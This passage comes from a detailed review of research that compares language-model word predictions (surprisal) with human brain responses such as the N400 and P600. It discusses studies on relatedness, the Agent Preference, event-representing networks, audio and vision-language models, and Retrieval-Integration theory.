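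Another research group has since found much the same in longer, natural texts. Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings*, analysed recordings of 56 people reading Dutch texts of about 600 words. They measured each word's relatedness to its context in ten ways and tested whether any of these measures improved predictions of the N400 that already used the word's probability, averaged over four GPT models. None of the eight measures built from word embeddings did. One of the two built from sentence embeddings, which represent a whole passage as a single list of numbers, gave very weak evidence of an effect, with the data less than three times as likely with the effect as without it.

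The word-embedding measure could have missed a real effect of relatedness, since averaging hundreds of words may blur the meaning of a long passage, as Østergaard and colleagues suggest. They also cite conflicting results. Salicchi and Hsu (2025) found that relatedness did not improve predictions of the N400 beyond surprisal but did help to predict the P600, whereas Krieger and colleagues (2024) found that models' word probabilities do not fully capture the role of context, especially relatedness.

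### Models against human guesses

People can use anything they know about the world to complete a sentence, so their guesses might be expected to match the N400 better than predictions learned from text. *So Cloze yet So Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) tested this on recordings from 334 people in nine British laboratories. The researchers tried to give human guesses every advantage. They used sentences that the original experimenters had designed to vary in cloze probability, and they removed every word that nobody had supplied, which left 15,551 trials from 94 sentences. They also tested cloze probability both in its original form and converted to surprisal.

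Surprisal from three models still fitted the N400 better than cloze did. The researchers compared the equations by AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra predictors. Lower scores are better, and a gap of 4 or more counts as substantial. Compared with cloze, AIC was 11.4 points lower for GPT-3, 8.4 lower for RoBERTa and 6.5 lower for ALBERT, a relative of BERT. Adding surprisal from any of these models to an equation with cloze improved it, but adding cloze to an equation with any of the three did not. The result depends on the quality of the model. GPT-2, the two recurrent networks and an older transformer called Transformer-XL all fitted the N400 worse than cloze, which was based on the guesses of 30 people.

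Cloze probabilities based on those 30 people are also noisy. If half of all readers would complete a sentence with a certain word, a sample of 30 could put its cloze probability anywhere from about 32% to 68%. GPT-3 may have outperformed cloze probability partly because it estimates the average reader's expectations with less noise. That would make it a better measure of expectation, but it wouldn't show that readers form their expectations from text statistics alone. The remaining words were fairly predictable, with an average cloze probability of 63%, so the comparison reveals little about anomalous words.

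### Why a predictor favours some nonsense

*Collateral facilitation* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2022) examines anomalous words. After "Meg will go to the park to walk her", readers expect "dog". "Tail" and "tyre" are both nonsensical there, and nobody supplied either as a completion, yet "tail" produces a smaller N400. It isn't obvious why a system built for prediction would prepare for "tail", which hardly any writer would put there, so some researchers took the effect as a sign of a separate associative process.

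Michaelov and Bergen ran sentences from three such experiments through eight transformers, the design behind most current language models. The eight were BERT, GPT-2 and six others from 2019 to 2021, the largest with 7.5 billion weights. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model and experiment, the related word had significantly lower surprisal than the unrelated one. The exception was BERT in one experiment, where surprisal did not differ significantly between related and unrelated words such as "brakes" and "poetry" after "The commuter drove to work in her". The third experiment tested relatedness to a whole event. After a passage about visiting an art exhibition and "waiting in a long", every model gave "painting" a lower surprisal than "toothbrush", which again matched readers' responses.

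These models were trained only to predict the next word, yet they gave "tail" a higher probability than "tyre", presumably because words with similar embeddings share some of each other's probability. This is good evidence that a predictor can produce the effect without a separate process. However, it covers only the direction of the effect, because Michaelov and Bergen did not test the surprisals against the recordings themselves. In *Strong Prediction*, where such a test was possible, GPT-3's predictions matched the direction of the effect but may have underestimated how much relatedness to the best ending helps readers.

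### Text statistics as a baseline

Trott and colleagues argue that psychologists should control for predictability from text when they use language to study some other kind of knowledge, such as experience of the physical world or an understanding of other people's minds. If people read descriptions of plausible events faster than descriptions of implausible ones, physical experience might explain the difference, but so might the fact that texts describe plausible events more often. Psychologists already control for word frequency in the same way before attributing an effect to other causes. Comparing equations with and without the experimental condition extends this control to predictability.

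Their case study of the N400 is the most favourable to text. They classify surprisal as fully accounting for the effects of cloze probability, relatedness and plausibility. This isn't independent support, since the case study summarizes *So Cloze yet so Far* and *Strong Prediction*, and Michaelov and Bergen are among its authors. It also slightly overstates the result for relatedness to the best ending. *Strong Prediction* added ratings and similarity scores to surprisal, but not the four-way condition itself, which Trott and colleagues recommend adding.

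The other case studies show that a text baseline can leave much of the variation in people's responses unexplained. In one, people read about a character who did or did not know that someone had moved an object, and then said where the character would look for it. GPT-3's probabilities, along with some background variables, explained about 33% of the variation between passages. Adding the character's knowledge raised this to about 66%. In another, people judged whether an object could serve an unusual purpose, such as using a shirt to dry oneself. The experimental condition explained about a third of the variation in their judgements, while GPT-3's surprisal explained only 13%. The N400 therefore seems to track text statistics more closely than these more deliberate judgements do.

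Even if a language model's predictions fully accounted for the N400, this would show only that a learner with nothing but text could produce the effect, as Trott and colleagues stress. People might still produce it in a different way. GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Trott and colleagues recommend following up a success with smaller models trained on more realistic amounts of text, but the N400 evidence from models trained on less text is weaker. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, GRNN was trained on the least text of the eight models, and its surprisal was the only one that did not significantly predict the N400 (p = 0.072). GRNN also has an older design, so the smaller amount of text may not be the cause.

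### Two readings of a successful match

Surprisal and the N400 could match because both reflect meaning, in which case a good match is a sign that the model has learned semantic structure from text. They could also match because the N400 follows surface statistics, such as how often words occur together, and neither measure reflects much meaning. The match would then be little evidence of understanding. Michaelov and Bergen mention both possibilities in *Collateral facilitation*. They see grounds for optimism, because similar predictions may come from similar representations, and for pessimism, because understanding language takes much more than the kind of prediction that the N400 reflects.

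The plausibility result best supports the first reading. GPT-3's surprisal correlated at 0.85 with people's plausibility ratings, and it accounted for everything the ratings could explain about the N400. Cloze probability and averaged embeddings together could not do this. GPT-3 therefore distinguishes "lonely" from "screened" by more than their general relatedness to the other words.

That something could still be fairly simple. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined the probabilities that models of up to 12 billion weights gave to words in ordinary web sentences. It found that a word's frequency, how often it follows the few words just before it, and its similarity to the context could together explain up to 98% of the variation. If these quantities nearly reproduce a model's predictions,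 they might also be enough to reproduce the match with the N400.

There are three reasons not to take the 98% as proof of the second reading. First, it is the highest figure, and models move away from the statistics of very short word sequences as training continues, especially larger models. Second, similarity to the context reflects word relatedness, which is a kind of meaning, so even on this reading the models represent meaning in a minimal sense. Third, and most importantly, ordinary sentences seldom contain meals that devour or customers who serve waitresses. A model could track such things very well with little effect on the average over web text, and the remaining variation could include the cases that matter here.

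*Strong Prediction* provides a partial test. GPT-3's surprisal greatly improved its equations even when they already included word frequency and similarity to the context. Frequency and similarity, two of the three simple quantities, are therefore not enough to explain the match. Michaelov and colleagues did not include the third, the statistics of short word sequences, which would be easy to add.

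*Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* points out that pictures and emojis also produce an N400, and most researchers regard the N400 as a general index of how easily people access meaning. The N400 as a whole therefore can't be a record of word statistics. Since GPT-3 learned only from text, the claim that text explains the N400 has to be limited to words in sentences, where readers might rely on what they have learned from language even if they use other knowledge for pictures.

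A better test would hold all three simple quantities constant and change only the composed meaning. Swapping the nouns in "which customer the waitress had served" meets most of these requirements, because the verb and the set of words before it stay the same. If at least four identical words separate the nouns from the verb, the statistics of sequences of up to five words ending at the verb cannot differ either. Any remaining change in surprisal would have to come from the order of more distant words.

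| Surprisal at the verb | N400 at the verb | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Both depend on who did what to whom |
| Changes | Does not change | The model's predictions use the roles, but the N400 does not reflect them |
| Does not change | Changes | The N400 reflects composed meaning that the model's predictions miss |
| Does not change | Does not change | Both may follow simpler statistics, and their match says little about understanding |

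The extra words would also give readers more time to work out the roles, and Stone and Rabovsky's German experiments suggest that such a delay can change the N400. The conclusion would apply to delayed verbs but might not hold for immediate ones.

### Sentences that set grammar or roles against association

The main objection to the prediction view is that its best evidence comes from sentences that could hardly have revealed this kind of difference. In *Strong Prediction* and *Collateral facilitation*, the conditions differ only in the last or critical word, so nobody in the context changes roles. Words more similar to their context also tended to have lower surprisal, with correlations of −0.46 for GloVe and −0.61 for fastText, so relatedness and predictability mostly predict the same results. When two explanations usually agree, a large data set can show which fits slightly better, but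 not what happens when they disagree.

Michaelov and colleagues identify some sentences for which language-model predictions and the N400 disagree. Readers' N400 to "eat" was not reliably larger in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat" than when the subject was "boys". Nor was their N400 to "menu" reliably larger in "John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu" than when John had just entered. In both examples, the critical word fits the general topic but not the event. Michaelov and colleagues considered it an open question whether surprisal could explain such results, because the only earlier attempt had used recurrent networks. Given later results from Lee and colleagues, the recurrent design is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, although the models they tested are also much weaker than GPT-3.

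One reply is that readers predict "devour" and that its ending makes too little difference to show up in the N400. Adding the probabilities of a verb's forms makes this exact. In the invented example from earlier, "devoured" had a surprisal of 6 bits after "The hearty meal was" and "devouring" had 14. Their probabilities, 1/64 and 1/16,384, add to 257/16,384, which gives the verb a surprisal of about 6 bits in either form. This removes the over-prediction, and the explanation still relies only on predictions learned from text. It also fits the N400's weak response to the predictability of function words, since endings such as "-ing" have a similar grammatical role.

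The same reply doesn't work for the egg sentence. "Eat" has the same form whether its subject is boys or eggs, so adding up the probabilities of the verb's forms hardly changes any difference in surprisal. If a strong model assigns "eat" a much lower probability after "the eggs would only" than after "the boys would only", the prediction view needs another explanation for the small N400. Perhaps readers predict from the topic of a sentence before they have worked out the roles in it. If so, the N400 doesn't quite measure the probability of a word given the whole preceding context.

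## The view that models also need representations of events, roles and the world

Some researchers hold that an adequate model needs representations of roles, events or the world in addition to word prediction. Their main argument is that adding such information to surprisal improves predictions of the N400. If including who did what to whom improves the fit, surprisal seems to lack some of that information. Michaelov and colleagues used the same kind of test with GPT-3 and reached the opposite conclusion.

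The test depends on a good estimate of surprisal. Imagine that the N400 depends only on how surprising a word really is to readers, and that a language model measures this with some random error. Let V be a variable, such as the roles in the sentence, that has no effect of its own but has a correlation of r with true surprisal. If true surprisal and V each have a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of e, a regression on measured surprisal and V gives these weights:

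- weight of measured surprisal = (1 − r²) / (1 + e − r²)
- weight of V = er / (1 + e − r²)

With no error, V correctly gets a weight of zero. If r = 0.5, V's weight is a sixth of surprisal's when e = 0.25 and two-thirds of it when e = 1. V therefore appears more important when the language model is worse. Something like this probably happened in *Strong Prediction*, where relatedness seemed to matter until GPT-3's surprisal replaced cloze probability.

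Even a real improvement shows only that next-word probability leaves something out. The model's internal states may still contain it, and a model might be able to learn it from text.

### Taking the first noun to be the doer

In some sentences the reader learns only at the end who did what. The German clause "dass Bertram Surferinnen gratuliert hat" means "that Bertram congratulated surfers". Replacing the final "hat" with the plural "haben" changes the meaning to "that surfers congratulated Bertram". Neither noun's form shows its role, so only the last word distinguishes the two meanings. According to *Broadening the Agent Preference Hypothesis Through Experiencers*, that word produced an N400 effect when it revealed that Bertram was the one congratulated. The usual explanation is the Agent Preference, which holds that readers first take an ambiguous noun to be the agent and have to revise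 this when it turns out to be the patient.

Experience with German could produce the same effect, since German sentences usually put the agent first. Huber, Sauppe and colleagues (2024), in *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures*, tried to separate the two explanations by reanalysing experiments in three languages. A noun without a case marker is rarely the patient in German, more often in Hindi, and commonly in Basque. A model trained on text should therefore learn to expect agents most easily in German, then Hindi, then Basque. If readers of all three languages favour agents, surprisal should leave more of the brain response unexplained in Hindi and Basque than in German.

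The Hindi sentences began with an inanimate noun that the verb later revealed to be the patient. The verb produced a larger N400 when the noun lacked the marker "ko", which would have identified it as an object from the start. The Basque sentences had only one participant, who either did something, as in "danced", or underwent something, as in "fell". When the form of the noun phrase did not show its case, verbs like "fell" produced a larger N400 than verbs like "danced".

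Huber and colleagues estimated surprisal in each language with a small recurrent network, GPT-2, and either BERT or RoBERTa, all far weaker than the models of 2026. In German, BERT and GPT-2 gave the last word a higher surprisal when the first noun turned out to be the patient, in line with the N400. Hindi GPT-2 showed the same effect, but it was larger when the verb described a completed action, a difference that readers did not show. Basque GPT-2 gave verbs like "fell" a higher surprisal than verbs like "danced" whether or not the noun's case was visible. This matched the N400 when the case was hidden, but when it was visible, readers had a larger N400 to verbs like "danced".

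The researchers then predicted the voltages themselves, from surprisal, the Agent Preference (a yes-or-no variable), both or neither. They compared these equations by Bayesian stacking, which mixes their predictions instead of picking one winner. Each equation predicts every observation yᵢ as if it had been fitted to all the others. The procedure then finds the weights wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that maximize

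(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | all other observations, equation k)

An equation's weight depends on how much it improves the mixture, so an equation nearly as good as the best one may get almost no weight if the two make the same predictions. A weight of 70% therefore doesn't mean the equation has a 70% chance of being true. The effects in the table are the strongest estimates over the scalp, in microvolts.

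| Language | Highest weight | Next highest | Agent Preference effect | Surprisal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Agent Preference and recurrent-network surprisal, 70% | Recurrent-network surprisal alone, 18% | −0.95 | −6.63 |
| Hindi | Agent Preference and BERT surprisal, 53% | Agent Preference alone, 38% | −0.46 | −0.99 |
| Basque | Agent Preference and RoBERTa surprisal, 53% | Agent Preference and recurrent-network surprisal, 29% | −1.33 | −2.43 |

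In every language, the equation with the most weight included both variables. The Agent Preference effect was about a sixth of the surprisal effect in German, a bit less than half in Hindi and a bit more than half in Basque, which is the order that Huber and colleagues had predicted. (The surprisal effect compares verbs two standard deviations above and below the average. A narrower range would raise all three ratios but keep their order.)

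### Whether weaker models explain the gradient

The gradient looks less like a difference in the Agent Preference when the effects are expressed in microvolts, because the Agent Preference effect was about twice as large in German as in Hindi. The German ratio is low because surprisal had such a large effect there. The same pattern would appear if the Hindi and Basque models estimated surprisal less well. In the invented example above, raising the error variance from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the ratio from a sixth to a half, even though roles have no real effect.

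Huber and colleagues consider this explanation because their Hindi and Basque transformers were trained on less text than the German ones. They compared the average surprisal of correct sentences with that of versions scrambled into an ungrammatical order. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave the scrambled versions a higher surprisal in every language. Only the recurrent networks did poorly, performing at chance in Hindi and barely above it in Basque. The researchers conclude that the Hindi and Basque transformers are unlikely to be worse than the German ones.

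This answer is only partly convincing, because the test measures knowledge of word order. In the Hindi and Basque experiments, readers work out the role from the verb's meaning, so a model has to have learned which verbs go with which kinds of noun. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that learning this may take more text. Higher test scores also didn't reliably mean better predictions of the brain data. Basque GPT-2 had the highest score of any model but contributed little to the predictions, while the most useful surprisal for German came from the recurrent network, which scored lowest of the three German models. Weaker models could therefore still explain the gradient.

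The evidence that surprisal needs some addition is stronger than the evidence for the gradient because it held in all three languages, but it doesn't show that the addition has to be the Agent Preference. In German and Hindi, that variable is "yes" in exactly the conditions where the original experiments found a larger N400, so the analysis resembles the test of the experimental condition that Trott and colleagues recommend. It shows that these models' surprisal left part of the difference between conditions unexplained, and anything else that differed between the conditions could be responsible. The German result has a further weakness, because the recurrent network's surprisal separated the two kinds of sentence less clearly than BERT's or GPT-2's, which left more for the Agent Preference to explain.

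Other languages provide more direct evidence that the preference is not just a habit learned from word order. Äiwoo, an Oceanic language, normally puts the patient first, yet its speakers still had a larger N400 when an unmarked noun for a person turned out to be the patient. The effect reversed for inanimate nouns. *The effect of animacy on the agent preference* found a related pattern in Basque reading times. People read faster after an initial agent than after an initial patient when the noun referred to a person, with no clear difference for inanimate nouns. A yes-or-no principle therefore seems too crude, and Huber and colleagues suggest a graded version that depends on features such as animacy. They say that these might be easier to learn from text.

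They nevertheless believe that the preference comes from outside language, perhaps from how people perceive events. Viewers can tell who is acting on whom in a picture shown for less than a tenth of a second. But ordinary speech may also teach the preference. Huber, Küntay and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Preference in Ontogeny*, trained a network to identify roles in what adults say to children in Tagalog, English and Turkish. The network could predict agents very well from hardly any context, wherever they appeared in the sentence, but needed more information to predict patients. The training data labeled the roles, so the network didn't have to discover from words alone that agents and patients exist. But a learner that already has those categories could come to expect agents without an innate preference for them.

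### A network trained to work out the event

The Agent Preference adds one fact about roles to surprisal, whereas the Sentence Gestalt model represents the whole event that a sentence describes. One part of the model processes the sentence word by word and updates an internal layer of 1,200 units. The other part uses that layer to answer questions about the event.

For "The boy opened the door", the training questions include what role the boy has (agent) and what fills the role of patient (the door). The network has to answer every question after each word. After "The boy", it can only guess the patient. After "opened", a door is a good guess, and the word "door" then supplies the answer. Training adjusts the network to make its answers more accurate, so it learns to predict the event before the sentence is complete.

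The questions are used only in training. To compare the model with the N400, researchers give it a sentence and record how much each word changes the internal layer:

updateₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ,ₜ − aᵢ,ₜ₋₁|

Here aᵢ,ₜ is the activation of unit i after word t, and n is the number of units. Suppose there are only four units, with activations of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 before a word and 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after it. The changes are 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.5, so the update is their average, 0.25. The update can differ from surprisal. If a reader expects "sofa" and sees "couch", the word may have a high surprisal but should hardly change the reader's representation of the event.

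Alessandro Lopopolo and Milena Rabovsky compared the two measures in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*. They trained a Sentence Gestalt model and a word-prediction network on the same text, about 8 million words of English. The two networks had nearly the same design apart from their output. Lopopolo and Rabovsky used brain recordings that Frank and colleagues had collected.

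Both measures predicted the N400, and each improved an equation that already contained the other. Adding the update to surprisal lowered AIC by 23 points (χ² = 24.7, p < 0.001), and adding surprisal to the update lowered it by 6 (χ² = 8.0, p < 0.005). The two measures were correlated at only 0.16, so they were largely distinct.

The Sentence Gestalt update improved the equation even more, by 39 points, when Lopopolo and Rabovsky trained the model without help from a much larger text. In its training answers, they replaced fastText embeddings, which other researchers had built from Wikipedia and news, with plain word identities. Because the main comparison set a change inside one network against the output of another, they also measured the change inside the word-prediction network. This change helped to predict the N400 alongside surprisal (p < 0.004), but not once the equation included the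 Sentence Gestalt update (p = 0.321). Learning to identify events thus seems to have produced internal changes closer to the N400 than learning to predict words did.

This is good evidence that the training task matters, but weaker evidence that word prediction is not enough. A recurrent network trained on 8 million words is much easier to outperform than GPT-3, and the invented example shows how a poor measure of surprisal can make other variables look important. Lopopolo and Rabovsky treat a comparison with GPT-2 as secondary because that model has more weights and training text. That makes sense for isolating the effect of the task, but a test of the prediction view needs the best surprisal estimates available. The equations also left out word frequency and position. The researchers argue that a theory of the N400 should explain the effects of these variables, so controlling for them would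 remove part of what the update is meant to explain. But without those controls, some of the update's advantage could come from simple properties of words.

The Sentence Gestalt model's role labels came from software that analysed the sentences in its training text. The model had no pictures and no experience of the things the sentences described. Its success supports adding roles to a model, but not the claim that a model must learn them from something other than text.

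This view is attractive mainly because it can explain the small N400 to "eat" in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat". An earlier Sentence Gestalt model, trained on a small artificial language, reproduced that result along with many other N400 effects. Lopopolo and Rabovsky suggest that readers briefly take the eggs to be what someone eats, because that is their usual role, so "eat" changes the imagined event very little. On their account, the later P600 reflects the correction of that reading. The Agent Preference therefore can't be absolute, since a reader who firmly took the eggs to be the agent should be surprised by "eat". The 2024 comparison used sentences from novels, which contained no such anomalies, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

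### The sentences that GPT-2 predicts worst

Researchers chose in advance to add agent roles and event updates. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, instead started with the models' failed predictions and looked for what they had in common. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Eight people read one chapter of a Harry Potter novel and four read another, with each word shown for half a second. Another person listened to six stories.

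The researchers fed GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, each word along with the 19 before it, and used the model's internal states to predict the MEG signal. They then ranked the sentences by average prediction error and compared the 100 worst with 100 that the model predicted well. They used GPT-3 to propose descriptions that might distinguish the two sets, and another language model to check those descriptions against held-out sentences.

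For the novel, the best descriptions included emotional intensity, conflict between characters, body language and characters interacting with their environment. Zhou and colleagues grouped these under two themes, social and emotional intelligence and physical commonsense. However, "complex sentence structures or grammar" scored as high as emotional intensity, and neither theme covers it. The description about interacting with the environment, which best fits the physical theme, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The prompt may also have led GPT-3 to list well-known weaknesses of language models, because it described the worst-predicted sentences as ones where language models and humans responded differently.

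Zhou and colleagues asked ten people to check the descriptions in 1,400 trials. In each trial, a person saw a description and two sentences, one badly predicted and one well predicted, and chose the sentence that fitted the description better. The table compares the ten highest-ranked descriptions with the ten lowest-ranked.

| Descriptions | Badly predicted sentence fits better | Equally true | Well-predicted sentence fits better |
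|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-ranked | 377 (53%) | 122 (17%) | 209 (30%) |
| Ten lowest-ranked | 336 (49%) | 159 (23%) | 196 (28%) |

The check supports the themes only weakly. The two rows differ significantly (p = 0.024), but mostly because people answered "equally true" more often for the low-ranked descriptions. The preference for badly predicted sentences was only slightly stronger for the high-ranked descriptions (p = 0.093), and people preferred badly predicted sentences even for descriptions the method had ranked last. Perhaps these sentences were longer or more eventful, so that almost any description fitted them better.

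The researchers then trained GPT-2 XL further on questions about each theme. One data set asks about feelings and social situations, such as how someone would feel after bursting into tears at work. The other asks how to do everyday physical tasks, such as what to do with butter after boiling it. Training on either set improved predictions at most MEG sensors between about 50 and 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. The improvement was larger for words from the theme, between 200 and 275 milliseconds for social words and between 150 and 225 milliseconds for physical ones. The improvement did not come from better word prediction in general, since the further-trained models were no better than the original at predicting words in other chapters of the novel.

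Both sets of questions consist entirely of text. If more text can narrow the gap, the gap shows at most that GPT-2 XL had not learned enough from its original training, or had not represented what it learned in a form the regression could use. It doesn't show that text is insufficient. A repeat of the analysis with Llama-2 7B, a newer text-trained model, supports the same conclusion. Its worst-predicted sentences still involved actions, movements and objects, but the social and emotional theme had largely disappeared.

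The physical theme lasted longer, but it may have little to do with physical reasoning. The annotators labelled any word for a person or tangible object, such as "staircase" or "steak", as physical. Better predictions for these words could therefore come from better representations of concrete nouns rather than of how objects behave. The gains also ended before the N400 peaks at about 400 milliseconds. They concern the similarity between a model's states and early brain activity, and it is unclear whether they would help explain any of the N400 mismatches.

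### Knowing who is speaking

Listeners use a speaker's voice to interpret their words, but text leaves the voice out. "The first time I got pregnant" is unremarkable in a woman's voice and very odd in a man's. A model that receives only the transcript must assign "pregnant" the same surprisal in both cases, however well it has learned from text.

Wu, Duan and Cai (2025), in *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models*, tested two models that take sound as input, Qwen2-Audio (7 billion weights) and Ultravox 0.5 (8 billion). The human data came from 60 Mandarin speakers who heard 80 sentences, each in a fitting and an unfitting voice. Mismatches that went against a stereotype, such as a man planning to get a manicure, produced an N400 effect. Biologically impossible mismatches, such as a man describing his pregnancy, produced a P600 effect.

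Qwen2-Audio gave the critical word a higher surprisal when the voice didn't fit what was said, even after the researchers accounted for how surprising the word was in the transcript (p = 0.037). The effect also appeared in English versions of the sentences (p < 0.001). Ultravox showed no reliable effect of the voice in either language. A model that takes sound as input therefore still has to learn how voices relate to what people say.

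Neither model reproduced the human distinction between the two kinds of mismatch. Qwen2-Audio's surprisal rose by a similar amount for both, so it over-predicted the N400 to biological mismatches. Grammatical errors show a similar pattern, in which surprisal also rises but the brain's main response is a P600. A man's manicure and a man's pregnancy are both unlikely topics, and surprisal gives only a single number per word, which doesn't distinguish between the reasons a word is unlikely. The similar rise therefore doesn't show that Qwen2-Audio represents male pregnancy as possible. To separate these reasons, some researchers split surprisal into two parts, one for the N400 and one for the P600.

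Qwen2-Audio's surprisal also predicted the size of the N400 on single trials (p = 0.002), but not that of the P600 (p = 0.229). The N400 result is limited evidence about voices, because the 80 sentences had different critical words, and some of these were more predictable than others whoever was speaking. The prediction could have come mainly from those differences in predictability, which can be estimated from a transcript alone.

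### Whether learning from images helps

Researchers can test whether experience of the world improves a model's match with the brain by comparing models trained on text alone with models trained on both images and text. The comparison is fairest when both kinds of model receive only text as input, because a model that also receives the picture shown to the participant has an advantage.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, compared three text-only models with vision-language models built from them: Qwen2 with Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-LLM with DeepSeek-VL, and Mistral with Idefics2. All six models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters. People read 148 sentences from science and technology articles while a brain scanner measured blood flow (fMRI) and a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers predicted the fMRI and eye-tracking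 data from the models' attention weights, which control how much each word's representation draws on the words before it.

Across the whole cortex, learning from images made almost no difference. The paired models' scores, based on correlations between predicted and recorded activity, differed by 0.0014 or less. The researchers had decided to treat scores within 0.01 of each other as practically equal, and all three pairs met this standard. This rules out all but very small average gains.

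An average can hide gains for particular sentences. Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL improved relative to their text-only partners as sentences became more visual, as measured by people's ratings of how strongly words relate to vision. Visual content accounted for only 2.0% and 2.8% of the differences between sentences, after controlling for sentence length and source article. The same two models were also better than their partners at predicting when readers would look back at earlier words. Idefics2 had neither advantage, perhaps because its training changed the original language model less. In a smaller Qwen2 pair, the vision-language model also predicted these eye movements better, but the effect of visual content was not significant.

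Where the vision-language models did show a gain, images may not be the cause. These models had trained on between 225 billion and 1.4 trillion additional tokens, many of them text. Wu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of images from that of extra training would require a text-only model trained on the same number of additional tokens.

Studies of single concepts have given mixed results. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) found that vision-language models tended to match brain responses to concept words better than text-only models did, whether people saw the word with a picture or in a sentence. But Wu, Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anna Bavaresco and Raquel Fernández in which text-only models did as well as vision-language models or better. The advantage is clearer when the experiment includes images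 and sound. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) reports that models trained on more than one kind of input better matched responses in several language regions, and that the video and sound given to the models only partly explained the better match.

Brain activity can also suggest that meaning is grounded in sensory and motor experience without showing that a model needs such grounding. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* found that responses to nouns in an audiobook extended into areas compatible with the sensorimotor cortex, which handles touch and movement. The researchers compared these responses with Llama 3.2 only by word class, such as noun or verb. They did not test whether a model with sensory experience would predict the responses better.

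Some theories predict that images should make little difference to the N400 in particular. Trott and colleagues describe accounts in which people use the statistics of language as a shortcut for quick or shallow understanding, and rely on experience of the world when a task demands more. The small average gain in fMRI is compatible with this, but fMRI is too slow to isolate the N400. A more direct test would be to give matched models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL, the same amount of extra text and compare their surprisals for "eat" after "the eggs would only" and "the boys would only". If learning from images brought the difference in surprisal between the two contexts closer to the difference in the N400, that would be much better evidence that the text-only model's predictions lacked knowledge of the world.

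## The view that the N400 is the wrong measure of expectation

The N400 to "eat" after "For breakfast the eggs would only" may be small simply because eggs and eating go together. Some researchers think the N400 mainly reflects how hard it is to retrieve a word's meaning from memory, and that related words in the context make this easier even if the word doesn't fit the sentence. If they are right, the predictions of a system that predicts words well should differ from the N400 whenever a word is closely related to the context but unlikely to come next. Such a mismatch would count in the model's favour, and the P600 would be the better measure of what readers expect.

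### Retrieving a word's meaning and fitting it in

The most explicit version of this view is Retrieval-Integration theory, which Harm Brouwer and colleagues proposed in 2012. It divides the processing of each word into two steps, which Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*, write as functions:

- retrieve(word form, utterance context) → word meaning
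- integrate(word meaning, utterance context) → utterance meaning

The utterance context is the meaning that the reader has built up so far. The N400 reflects the effort of retrieval, and the P600 reflects the effort of integration. Brouwer and colleagues also built a neural network with a layer for each step. The network's simulated N400 is proportional to how much a word changes the retrieval layer, and its simulated P600 is proportional to how much the word changes the integration layer.

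After "The hearty meal was", the context makes the meaning of "devour" easy to retrieve whatever its ending, so "devouring" and "devoured" produce similar N400s. "Devouring" is harder to fit into the sentence, because the meal would have to do the eating, and this difficulty produces the P600. The theory allows expectancy to affect the N400, since an expected word is also easier to retrieve. Its more distinctive claim is that the P600 depends on expectancy, not association.

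Kim and Osterhout proposed a different explanation of their result. Readers combine "meal" and "devour" into a plausible event without waiting to analyze the grammar, so the N400 stays small, and the P600 arises when the grammar contradicts this event. Both explanations fit the meal sentence, but they differ for sentences whose words don't suggest a plausible event. Kim and Osterhout's account implies a large N400 for these sentences, whereas the retrieval account allows a small one if the context has made the word's meaning easy to retrieve.

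The best-known N400 sentences cannot test the retrieval account. In "He spread the warm bread with socks", "socks" is unexpected and unrelated to bread, while "butter" would be both expected and related. Testing it requires sentences that vary association and expectancy separately.

### Three experiments that separate association from expectancy

In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) tested language models on three German experiments with such sentences. The original experimenters had other people rate, from 1 to 7, how related the critical word was to the context, how plausible the sentence was, or both. The table gives the average ratings and describes each brain response relative to the first sentence of its group.

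| Context | Word | Relatedness | Plausibility | Cloze probability | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharpened, before stacking wood | axe | 6.3 | not rated | 67% | baseline | baseline |
| sharpened, before watching a film | axe | 2.1 | not rated | 64% | larger | similar |
| ate, before stacking wood | axe | 6.3 | not rated | 0.8% | larger | larger |
| ate, before watching a film | axe | 2.1 | not rated | 0.8% | largest | larger |
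| entered the restaurant | menu | 6.3 | 6.3 | 38% | baseline | baseline |
| left the restaurant | menu | 6.3 | 2.4 | 13% | similar | larger |
| entered the apartment | menu | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.8% | larger | larger after a correction |
| dismissed | tourist | word repeated | 5.8 | 80% | baseline | baseline |
| weighed | tourist | word repeated | 3.7 | 9% | similar | larger |
| signed | tourist | word repeated | 1.4 | 2% | similar | largest |

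In the axe experiment, by Aurnhammer and colleagues, 40 people read sentences in German, where word order allows a clause between the verb and its object, roughly "Yesterday sharpened the lumberjack, before he stacked the wood, the axe". The verb determined whether readers expected "axe", and the inserted clause determined how many related words they had just read. Both affected the N400, and their effects were additive. Only the verb affected the P600, which supports the theory's more distinctive claim.

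Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker (2019), in *Event-related potentials index lexical retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) during language comprehension*, ran the restaurant experiment with 26 students. The second sentence was always "Before long, he opened the menu", and only the sentence before it changed. Both sentences are grammatical, so a P600 can't come from repairing the grammar.

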